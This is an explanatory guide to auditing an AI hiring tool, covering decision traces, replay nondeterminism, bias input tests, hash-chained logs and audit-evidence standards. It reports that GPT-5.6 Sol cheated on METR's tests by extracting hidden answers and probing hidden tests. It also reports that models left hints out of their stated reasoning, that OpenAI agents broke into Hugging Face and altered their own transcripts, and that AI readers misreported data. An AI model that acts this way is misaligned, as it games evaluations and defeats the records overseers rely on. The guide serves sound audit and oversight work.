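A benchmark chosen from a vendor's brochure can help the auditor decide what to test. Re-judging 400 rejected applications gives better evidence about the employer's own applicants than any public score.

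### Cheating, and models that notice the test

A model sometimes gets the right result without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

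METR was trying to estimate the model's "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
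| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

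To detect this kind of problem, the auditor has to read transcripts, which record what the model did to reach its answer. The employer's CV-sorting tool might find a shortcut. If the auditor names the invented applications "qualified_017" and "unqualified_018" and the tool passes on the file names, the model can get a perfect score from those names without reading the CVs.

Transcripts can also help explain ordinary errors. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which models made errors in simple text procedures. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. If an auditor sees the tool conclude that an applicant meets every requirement and then recommend rejection, the auditor learns more than the error rate alone would show.

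A model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it is harder to deal with. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. It warns that if later models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection, so a clean test result can be harder to interpret than a bad one.

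The employer's auditor can reduce this risk by making tests resemble real work. Invented applications shouldn't all have the same layout, or phone numbers that obviously don't exist. The auditor could send them through the careers page over several weeks and tell only one member of the board's audit committee, who can withdraw them afterwards. Keeping the test secret from the recruitment team also prevents them from handling the applications with special care.

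The auditor should then compare the tests with live data. Suppose the tool recommended advancing 165 of 500 real applications in February, and the auditor runs the same 500 again in March through a test account. If the tool now recommends advancing 240, it is more likely that someone changed the model or a setting, or that the test account works differently, than that the model detected the test. Until the auditor finds the cause, they shouldn't use results from the test account as evidence of how the tool treated applicants during the audit period.

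## Evidence that traces one decision from input to result

The auditor estimates that 3% of recommended rejections were wrong, but a rejected applicant can't tell from that estimate whether theirs was one of them. Someone has to examine the individual decision to find out. In its tracing claim, the employer says it has the records to do this for any rejection.

A decision trace is a set of linked records that shows the input, the system version, the output and what a person did with the result. It is easy to keep these records without linking them. For example, an employer could store a CV, the model's output and the rejection email in three separate databases and be unable to match them because they share no identifier.

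### A rejection on 14 January

On 14 January, someone applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The tool scores the application at 44 out of 100, below the rejection threshold of 50, and a recruiter confirms the rejection. The employer switches to the vendor's new model on 20 January, and the vendor retires the old one on 1 February. When the auditor arrives on 1 March, the employer can no longer run the model that produced the score.

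A full trace of the decision would contain these fields:

| Field | Entry for this application |
|---|---|
| Time | Application arrived 09:12; tool scored it 09:13; recruiter opened it 14:05 and decided 14:07; rejection went out 16:30 |
| Input | The two-page CV, and the text that the tool extracted from it |
| Data retrieved | The job's requirements, including two years' experience of supervising staff |
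| Model and prompt version | The vendor's exact version name; version 12 of the employer's instructions |
| Settings | Temperature 0; maximum length of the answer |
| Raw output | A score of 44, and a sentence stating that the applicant has not supervised staff |
| Threshold or rule applied | Reject below 50 |
| Tools called | CV-reading software, with its version number |
| Human reviewer | The recruiter's staff number |
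| Override | None |
| Final action | Rejection email, with its text |

From these fields, the auditor can establish that the recruiter opened the application before the rejection went out, and can check whether the threshold matches the one the manager approved. The auditor can also answer some what-if questions. For example, if the employer had raised the threshold from 40 to 50 in November, this applicant's score of 44 would have been high enough to advance under the old threshold.

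The extracted text in the trace stops at the end of the CV's first page, so the model never received the second page, which lists four years as a shift supervisor. An employer that kept only the original CV couldn't have discovered this from its records. The auditor can now check the other traces for extracted text that is missing pages.

But the auditor would need the old model to find out whether the applicant would have scored 50 or more if the second page had reached the model, whether the same text would have scored 44 on another run, and whether something else, such as a career gap, lowered the score.

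### Four kinds of evidence that people call "explainability"

A vendor that promises "explainable" decisions could mean any of the following:

- a **record** of what happened, like the trace above
- a **replay**, in which someone runs the same input through the same system to reproduce the output
- an **input test**, which changes part of the input to find out whether it mattered
- the model's **stated reasons**, which are text that the model itself generated.

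An organisation can keep a good record of a decision without being able to explain how the system reached it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain the system. It lists poor logging among the main obstacles to auditability.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

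A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks a token. The decoder often picks partly at random, using a generator that produces the same "random" numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the model, input, decoding rule, random numbers and numerical environment are all the same, the output will be too.

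A model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder removes the random choice by always taking the most probable token. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers inside the model. If two tokens are nearly tied, the tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and all the later tokens depend on that choice. An applicant's score could therefore depend on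 how busy the vendor's service was at 09:13. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab found that this effect of batch size was the main cause of the variation.

Hardware and numerical precision also affect the result, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often can't control the hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation has little effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Replays are therefore least reliable for close decisions, which are often the ones worth checking.

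A model can be made to repeat its output exactly. Thinking Machines Lab made all 1,000 outputs identical by changing the software so that batch size no longer affected them, which made it somewhat slower. But the vendor has to make this change. Hydari and Iqbal point out that customers of a hosted service usually can't remove the variation by fixing the seed.

If the vendor restored January's model and one replay gave a score of 47, the recorded 44 could still be correct. A hundred replays would be more informative. If 98 scored below 50, the rejection was typical of that model, and if only 55 did, the applicant was unlucky. But the replays would show only how the model tends to behave, so the auditor still wouldn't know what it did at 09:13 on 14 January. Ozturk and Aydiner rightly conclude that an audit has to rest on a record made at the time.

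### Testing which inputs mattered

The auditor can test whether a feature of an application affects the tool's decision by changing only that feature. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this method. One language model reads a few inputs and proposes features that might affect decisions. A model then writes two versions of each input, one with a proposed feature and one without, and the model under test receives both.

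For example, an auditor might submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant's name is typically male or female. The tool treats most pairs alike, but in 60 pairs it advances only the woman, and in 30 only the man. If the name made no difference, these 90 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.16% of the time. The effect is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. An auditor who tests 20 features has 20 opportunities for a false alarm, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% cut-off by the number of features. For 20 features the cut-off would be 0.25%, and this result would still be below it.

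The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring decisions, using 1,336 combinations of a CV and a job description. Every model showed at least one gender or race effect of about 3 to 5 percentage points that its written reasoning mostly left out. The effects favoured women and Black applicants. Some are less certain than others, since a third of the biases the researchers found across hiring, lending and university admissions had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

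These are averages, so the auditor can't infer from a 3-point effect that the name affected this applicant. To find out, they would have to vary the applicant's own CV and run each version many times. The most useful test here would add the missing second page, and it would have to use the old model.

### What a model's stated reasons are worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for treating this text as a faithful explanation. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include everything important, and the reasoning must be sound. A reader may spot an unsound step, but it usually takes an experiment to find out whether the answer depended on the steps or whether the text left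 out something important.

In one experiment, researchers inserted a hint containing an answer into the prompt. The models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table for approximate sums. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

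Barez and colleagues consider reasoning actively misleading if it presents a decision process other than the real one, as in the hint experiment. They consider reasoning that leaves out a shortcut incomplete, but say it may still be useful if someone validates it. Sometimes a model makes an arithmetic error and later uses the correct number without comment, so its answer is right even though its written reasoning is wrong.

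Some evidence also favours written reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that hint experiments can overstate the problem, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. It also cites evidence that models may continue to "reason" long after they have settled on an answer. A current model can probably compare a CV with a short list of requirements without writing anything down, which is a reason to expect less faithful reasoning from the employer's tool. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even reasoning the model needs may omit something that influenced it.

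The tool's sentence about the warehouse applicant, "Has not supervised staff", was still useful. It contradicts the CV but is consistent with the text the model received, and that mismatch could have led the auditor to the missing page. A stated reason is a good lead because the auditor can check it against the record. But the sentence is almost no evidence that the career gap had no effect.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Evidence to rely on |
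|---|---|
| A recruiter opened the application before the rejection went out | The record |
| The employer used the approved model version and threshold | The record |
| The model would usually reject this application | Many replays on the same version |
| Applicants' sex or race affects the tool's decisions | Input tests on many applications, using the same version |
| The missing page caused this rejection | The record that it was missing, plus repeated input tests on the old version |
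| The tool considered only the job's requirements | No single kind is enough. Input tests can disprove the claim, but only for the features tested |

The employer needs only the record to support its tracing claim, so it could pass the audit on that claim without being able to explain any score.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use.

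Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for hiring tools, so an employer could argue that it complies without logging the prompt version, the raw output or the threshold. A regulator could reply that the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that nobody can trace a rejection without those fields.

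Technical standards may settle this before the logging rules start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A company that develops a tool for its own use can be both provider and deployer, so the employer could have both duties if it recruited in the EU. The vendor of the underlying language model might have no duty under Article 19 to keep its part of the trace. The articles also might not cover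 the recruiter's decision if it is recorded in separate recruitment software, because they apply to logs that the AI system generates automatically.

Keeping entries for six months is not long enough for the employer's audit. If the employer deleted each entry as soon as it could, it would delete the entries for 1 September on 1 March, the day the auditor starts. By the evidence cut-off on 15 May, everything up to the middle of November would be gone. The auditor should therefore ask the employer to suspend deletion well before the audit begins.

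### How a tamper-evident log works

Even a complete trace is weak evidence if someone could have changed it afterward undetected. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 64 characters. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing even a comma produces a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to construct other data with the same hash.

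In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before:

hᵢ = H(i, entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and i is the entry's position in the log. For the warehouse applicant, it works like this:

1. The system logs the application's arrival and stores a hash of that entry.
2. It logs the score of 44 together with the hash from step 1, and hashes the two together.
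3. It logs the recruiter's opening of the application together with the hash from step 2, and continues in the same way up to the rejection email.
4. The auditor later recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares it with the stored one.

Suppose the recruiter opened the application at 17:00, after the rejection email, and someone later changed the log entry to 14:05. The entry's contents would no longer match its hash. If the person replaced that hash too, the next entry would still contain the old one. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the hashes for every later entry.

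Someone who controls the storage can rewrite the chain in seconds. The employer can make such a rewrite detectable by sending the latest hash every evening to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. If somebody rewrote the chain in February, it would no longer match the hash sent on 14 January. The outside copy also shows if anyone has removed the most recent entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

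A valid chain doesn't prove that the entries were true. If the system logs "opened" whenever a recruiter uses the button that confirms 50 rejections at once, the chain will preserve a false entry. It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an application that the system never logged leaves no gap in the chain. To find that application, an auditor has to compare the log with other records.

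### AuditWeave and the Knowledge Layer Model

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small open-source program for keeping such a chain. The program has six types of entry: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision, and a person's sign-off. Each entry links to the entries it depends on, so an auditor can start from the rejection and work back to the CV.

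Nakrani altered test logs 2,000 times by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries, and the program detected every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the code works. The timings are more informative. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds in one test, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. If the employer logged six entries for each of its 30,000 applications, recording them all would take a few seconds over the six months, so computing time is a poor reason for not having a hash chain.

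AuditWeave assumes that the log entries were genuine when the system made them, and leaves depositing hashes with an outsider to future work. That is a serious omission for an audit, because the organisation that controls the log also has a reason to alter it.

Ozturk and Aydiner's Knowledge Layer Model specifies what a record of an AI answer should contain, including which evidence supports each claim. If the system couldn't measure something, the record must mark it as unmeasured and include the reason, instead of substituting a zero. The specification has six levels and lists what each fails to establish. A third party can verify a record at the highest level, but the answer it describes may still be wrong.

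Ozturk and Aydiner work for the organisation that develops the system they tested, and their results are internal. But many of the results are negative, which makes them easier to believe:

- In 118 of 221 cases, the system selected a passage containing the answer but lost it before it reached the model. After a repair, it kept all 221. A log of what the system had selected would have looked fine in every case, much as the employer's copy of the CV does.
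- An automatic score for whether evidence supported a claim relied on shared words. It gave contradicted claims a higher average (0.89) than supported ones (0.78), because changing a date can make a claim false while leaving most of its words the same. The score was also meant to separate claims that the evidence contradicted from claims it didn't address. On the measure used, guessing gives 0.5 and the target was at least 0.65, but it achieved 0.008.
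- A separate contradiction detector caught 52 of 59 contradictions in constructed examples. On real answers, the main version flagged only 33 of 59 that contained invented material, and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones.
- The researchers' verifiers accepted a synthetic record but not one from the live system. The live record passed the signature check, failed three others, and could not be measured on the remaining two.
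- An experimental method that supplied knowledge through the model's weights answered none of 15 questions correctly.

The tests also didn't cover whether anyone could recover the evidence behind an old answer after a system update, which an auditor usually needs to do. The specification is a useful list of things to ask for, but the tests don't show that a working system can deliver them. The employer would get most of the benefit by storing the fields in the 14 January trace under one identifier and depositing a hash every evening.

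### Agents, and logs that the vendor holds

The employer's tool calls the model once for each application, but an AI agent calls a model repeatedly. Each output can trigger an action, such as a web search, and the result becomes part of the next input. A difference of one token can change the search query and everything that follows. If each of 20 steps independently had a 98% chance of coming out the same when rerun, the whole run would come out the same about 67% of the time.

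If the employer replaced its tool with an agent that looks up applicants' former employers online, one entry per applicant would no longer be enough. For each step, the trace would need the exact text the model received, its output, the action the software took and the response. It should also include failures, since the software around a model may retry a request or continue without a result after a timeout, and a failed search might give an applicant a low score.

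Webpages change, so an auditor in March can't reproduce the results of a search from January. Hydari and Iqbal suggest saving the results of tool calls. If the same model version is still available, the auditor could then feed the saved results into the later steps and test those steps separately.

The vendor's part of the log is harder to get. The vendor may be the only party that knows which model version answered a request and how its servers handled it. If the employer's software requests the "latest" model, the employer's log can't show which version that was on 14 January. The employer should request a specific version, save the identifier the vendor attaches to each response, and require the vendor by contract to keep the matching log entries. A vendor that deletes log entries after 30 days would delete the 14 January entry on 13 February, more than two weeks before the auditor arrives.

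Ozturk and Aydiner advise buyers to ask a vendor for a sample of real output records, have an independent verifier check them, and request the evidence behind an output produced before the last system update. It's best to do this before signing the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to cooperate.

### Keeping full records under privacy law

A full trace of the warehouse application contains personal data, including the applicant's CV, the system's assessment of the applicant, and a record of what a recruiter was doing at 14:05. An auditor would prefer the employer to keep everything, but EU data-protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and lets people have it erased in some circumstances. The AI Act doesn't resolve this conflict, because Articles 19 and 26 make the six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data-protection law.

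One compromise, which AuditWeave supports, is to log a hash of a document instead of its contents. If the applicant later produces the CV, the auditor can confirm that it is exactly the same file. But if nobody kept the CV, the hash can't show whether it mentioned supervising staff. Hashing also does little to hide short entries. Anyone who sees the hash of "female" can hash the few likely answers and find the match, unless the employer adds a long random secret before hashing.

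Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, so personal data stored in the chain is hard to erase. The employer can instead keep the data in ordinary storage and put only a hash of it, made with a secret, in the chain. If the employer later erases a CV and the secret, the chain remains valid, and the auditor can see that a document existed but not what it contained. Lawyers may still disagree about whether the remaining hash is personal data.

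Redaction causes a similar problem. Ozturk and Aydiner explain that an auditor who receives a record with some fields removed may be able to check its signature but can't recompute the hash of the full contents. If the employer hashes each field separately, the auditor can still verify the fields they receive.

The employer also needs a retention period that it can defend to both an auditor and a privacy regulator. It could keep full traces until the audit and any appeals are over, then delete the CVs and keep only the versions, scores, thresholds and times. For this audit, the entries from 1 September must last until 15 May, about eight and a half months. The employer should adopt the schedule before the audit period begins, because an auditor will reasonably be suspicious of a deletion rule introduced in February.

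## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

Most of the evidence so far came from the employer, including the list of 20,000 recommended rejections from which the auditor drew samples. The list could be incomplete even if nobody lied, and the samples would then miss the same cases. For example, an analyst exporting the rejections might leave out those for vacancies that the employer later cancelled, because the usual monthly report excludes them. The auditor could then draw 59 reviews at random, find no problems in any of them, and learn nothing about the cancelled vacancies.

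Someone could also change or remove records on purpose. The checks in this section help with both problems, but they catch carelessness more reliably than skilled forgery.

### What makes evidence good enough

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem much longer than AI auditors have. The international standard on audit evidence is ISA 500, which Ireland has adopted as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). The equivalent for companies listed in the United States is *AS 1105*, issued by the PCAOB, which oversees their auditors. Neither standard binds the employer's auditor, because both cover audits of financial statements, but most of the reasoning applies to any kind of record.

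Both standards require evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher, and less when the evidence is of better quality. Collecting more evidence of the same poor quality doesn't help. For example, if the bulk-confirmation button logs applications as "opened" when nobody opened them, 10,000 of its log entries are no more reliable than ten.

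The relevance of evidence depends partly on where the auditor starts looking. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can test the recorded debts. That test can't find debts the company never recorded, so IAASA suggests looking at later payments and unpaid invoices instead. Similarly, the employer's auditor won't find unreviewed rejections by reading review records. The level of detail also matters, as the 2024 changes to AS 1105 emphasised, according to the Federal Register (2024). A six-month total of reviews could look adequate even if recruiters reviewed nothing in the week before Christmas.

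Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. Both standards generally favour evidence from knowledgeable outsiders over internal evidence, and evidence the auditor obtains directly over evidence that arrives indirectly. ISA 500 also prefers documents to oral accounts. Applied to the employer, this gives roughly the following order, from most to least reliable:

| Evidence | Reason for its place | What could still be wrong |
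|---|---|---|
| Delivery log that the email provider sends straight to the auditor | An outsider made it, and the employer never handled it | The employer may also send emails through another provider |
| Database query that the auditor watches | The auditor sees where the data comes from | Someone may have changed the database earlier |
| Vendor's invoice, forwarded by the employer | An outsider made it, but the employer handled it | The employer may have edited it or left one out |
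| Spreadsheet prepared by the employer | Its quality depends on the employer's own controls | A filter may have removed some rows |
| A recruiter's recollection | It is oral and came after the event | The recruiter may misremember, or fear a manager's reaction |

There are exceptions, since an outsider may know little about the subject. The vendor is independent of the employer but has its own reasons to deny changing the model without notice.

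Under both standards, interviews alone are not enough to show that a control worked. When auditors use information the company produced, they must evaluate whether it is accurate, complete and detailed enough for their purpose. AS 1105 lets them do this by testing either the information or the controls over it.

A newer part of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to the auditor, like the forwarded invoice. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did with it, then test either whether the company modified it or the company's controls over its handling of the information. The requirement applies to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025).

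The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which publishes ISA 500, released a draft revision of the standard in August 2026. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to "evaluate" relevance and reliability. Under the current text, they only have to "consider" both. The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would choose the ones that matter for each test, and wouldn't have to consider the authenticity of every document.

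The consultation runs until 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for the final text. Auditors still use the existing standard until then.

### How to test an extract

An extract is a copy of selected records, usually in a spreadsheet. An earlier guide by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines data reliability as accuracy and completeness for the data's intended use. The employer's extract could therefore be reliable enough to count applications by month but not to establish whether a review came before an email. Under GAO's current guide, auditors can adjust how much they test based on the risk.

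The simplest checks take an afternoon. Graduate School USA's *Assessing the Reliability of Computer-Processed Data Course (Self-Paced)* lists row counts, missing values, duplicates, identifiers and dates among the things to check. The auditor should run these checks before drawing a sample, to find gaps such as an extract with no applications from the second half of October.

**The auditor should compare counts from independent systems.** Two reports from one database will usually agree even if the database is wrong. Suppose the careers page recorded 30,000 applications and the tool's log contains 30,000 scores, but the vendor billed the employer for 30,410 calls to the model. The employer says its software repeats a call after a timeout. That is plausible, but someone might also have rerun applications to get different scores, so the auditor should check the error log for 410 timeouts.

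The auditor watches the employer's analyst run the query, checks that it uses the live database, and reads each filter. The auditor also notes the number of rows and copies the query and the result before anyone edits them. It also helps to bring the names of ten people who complained about being rejected during the audit period, to look for in the result. If two are missing, the query is probably excluding others as well.

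The auditor could instead get direct access to the database. Gomez and colleagues point out that access to technical information allows better assurance but increases security risk. Watching staff query the database is therefore a reasonable compromise. But watching in March doesn't show what the database contained in October, so the auditor should also ask for the log of administrators' changes.

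**Gaps in numbering can reveal missing records.** If the recruitment software numbers its entries consecutively, a jump from 48,210 to 48,331 suggests that 120 entries are missing. Some databases skip a number whenever a save fails, so a few scattered gaps are normal, but a block of 120 is harder to explain. An unbroken sequence is only weak reassurance, because someone with enough access could delete entries and renumber the rest. A hash-chained log with outside copies would expose that change.

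**An auditor can compare a file's creation date with its claimed date.** Suppose the employer produces a manager's approval for a change to the rejection threshold, dated 3 November, but the file's properties give a creation date of 24 February. This could be innocent, since copying a file can reset its creation date, so the auditor should look for the original in the manager's email or the ticket system. But if the document mentions the vendor's new model, which the employer adopted on 20 January, someone probably wrote it after 3 November. Under AS 1105, auditors don't have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work when they see a warning sign like this.

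ISA 500 also notes that auditors may need to ask an organisation to keep information it would normally delete. For the employer, that includes the email provider's delivery logs as well as the tool's own.

### Matching rejection emails to review records

To test the employer's claim about reviews, the auditor starts with the rejection emails and looks for the review behind each one. The email provider sends its delivery log directly to the auditor. The review records come from the recruitment software, through a query run while the auditor watches.

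The two systems may use different time zones. If the review log uses New York time and the email log uses Coordinated Universal Time, an email sent at 14:00 New York time in January is logged as 19:00. A review at 15:00 would then seem to have come before the email. The auditor has to convert the times to one time zone before comparing them, or they will miss emails that were sent before they were reviewed.

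Suppose recruiters confirmed 19,500 of the 20,000 recommended rejections and overruled 440. The other 60 have no review record. The email log contains 19,640 rejection emails from this stage of the process. The totals differ by 140, but that number is misleading, because some of the differences cancel out. Matching the records one by one gives a clearer picture:

| Result of the match | Number | What it means |
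|---|---|---|
| Email and confirmed review both exist | 19,480 | In 35 of these cases, the email went out before the recruiter opened the application |
| Second copy of an email | 100 | A nuisance for applicants, but irrelevant to the claim |
| Email with no review record | 60 | Exceptions, because the employer can't show that a review took place |
| Confirmed review with no email | 20 | Applicants who never heard back, or emails missing from the log |

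The 35 late reviews alone refute the claim that recruiters reviewed *every* application first. Adding the 60 missing records makes 95 exceptions, just under 0.5% of the 20,000. A random sample of 59 would have included none of them about 76% of the time.

The auditor finds the 20 reviews without an email by working in the other direction, from record to outcome. These reviews don't contradict the claim, but they may mean that the auditor's log is incomplete. If the employer sent those emails through another provider, that provider may also have sent rejections that nobody reviewed. The auditor could ask a few of the 20 applicants whether they received anything.

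Suppose all 60 emails without reviews went out on 22 and 23 December. If the recruitment software's entry numbers have no gap on those days, the software probably never created the review records, most likely because recruiters skipped the reviews. If 120 entries are missing, two for each application, someone may have deleted them. Which explanation is right greatly affects how far the auditor can trust the employer's other records.

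An auditor can't use matching to distinguish a real review from a click on the bulk-confirmation button. If a recruiter appears to have opened 50 applications in the same second, the auditor can check whether the server that stores the CVs sent any of them to the recruiter's computer at that time.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 shows how much a completeness check can change. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two staff members from METR, and one from Redwood Research on contract to METR, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and how the investigators gathered the evidence. They were investigating one incident rather than auditing against criteria, but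 like auditors, they had to rely on records supplied by the organisation they were examining.

They agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had put the data together. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

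The evidence was mainly messages that agents had posted on an improvised message board and transcripts of what each agent had done. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts. They asked for more and got about 200 others, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

OpenAI had selected these transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of steps in the break-in. Such a search is a sensible way to start an internal investigation, but it tends to find what the company already knows about. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

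After the first visit, the investigators had asked for broader data. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time, and the investigators agreed to go ahead without it and report the limitation. Once the test had shown how much was missing, OpenAI collected a broader set of 1,196 transcripts for a third visit. It used a simple rule that outsiders could understand, selecting any transcript from the relevant models and dates that mentioned the main message board. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

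The investigators then drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced it and six more to an agent but not to a specific action. They found no source for the last one. From this and a separate estimate of lost activity, they concluded that the data covered a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the board.

That seems a fair estimate, but 100 messages is a small sample. If 93 can be traced, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true share is above about 87%. The search may also have missed some of the other seven in the data. More importantly, the test started from the message board, so it couldn't reveal messages that agents had sent elsewhere. The investigators found some of these and believed they were a small minority.

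The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. The investigators estimated each action's time from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The test mostly covered stretches with many known times. They also asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes.

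Only on the third visit did they discover that agents had altered some of the transcripts that recorded them.

Everything the investigators examined came from OpenAI, so it would rank fairly low in the table above. The matching partly made up for this, because to hide an agent's part in the attack, OpenAI would have had to remove both the agent's transcript and its messages, or leave messages that nobody could trace. OpenAI also helped show that its first set was inadequate, which is modest evidence of good faith.

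The first 285 transcripts must have seemed like plenty for a two-day visit. The employer's auditor should run this kind of test in the first week, while there is still time to ask for more.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one million tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 working years to read.

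Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, traced messages, and picked out passages for people to read. The investigators write that a similar investigation would otherwise have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

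The AI agents also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. One search missed a case that the investigators already knew about, so they treated the search's total as an underestimate. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make bad behaviour seem more innocent.

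The AI agents' analysis was hard to check because it ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had too little time to read much of the output from three of the 12 searches. They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis was another weakness, because it was one of the two models involved in the incident and METR had caught it cheating on tests in June. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have.

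Auditors don't yet have finished international guidance on this. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) describes four planned guides on managing the quality of AI-enabled audit tools, and the full series is due for approval in June 2027. In the meantime, the employer's auditor can measure how well an AI reader works.

Suppose recruiters wrote a short note on each of the 19,500 rejections they confirmed, and the auditor wants to know how often the reason was unrelated to the job. A model reads all the notes and flags 300. The auditor could check the model's results in several ways.

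**Blind re-reading.** People re-read 100 of the flagged notes and 400 of the others, mixed together, without knowing which are which. They agree with the model on 80 of the flagged notes and find problems in four of the others. At those rates, about 240 of the 300 flagged notes have real problems, and so do about 192 of the other 19,200. The model therefore missed almost half the problems, even though only about 1% of the notes it passed had one. Because the sample contains only four misses, the total number missed could be anywhere from about 75 to 490. An auditor who re-read only the flagged notes would not find any of these.

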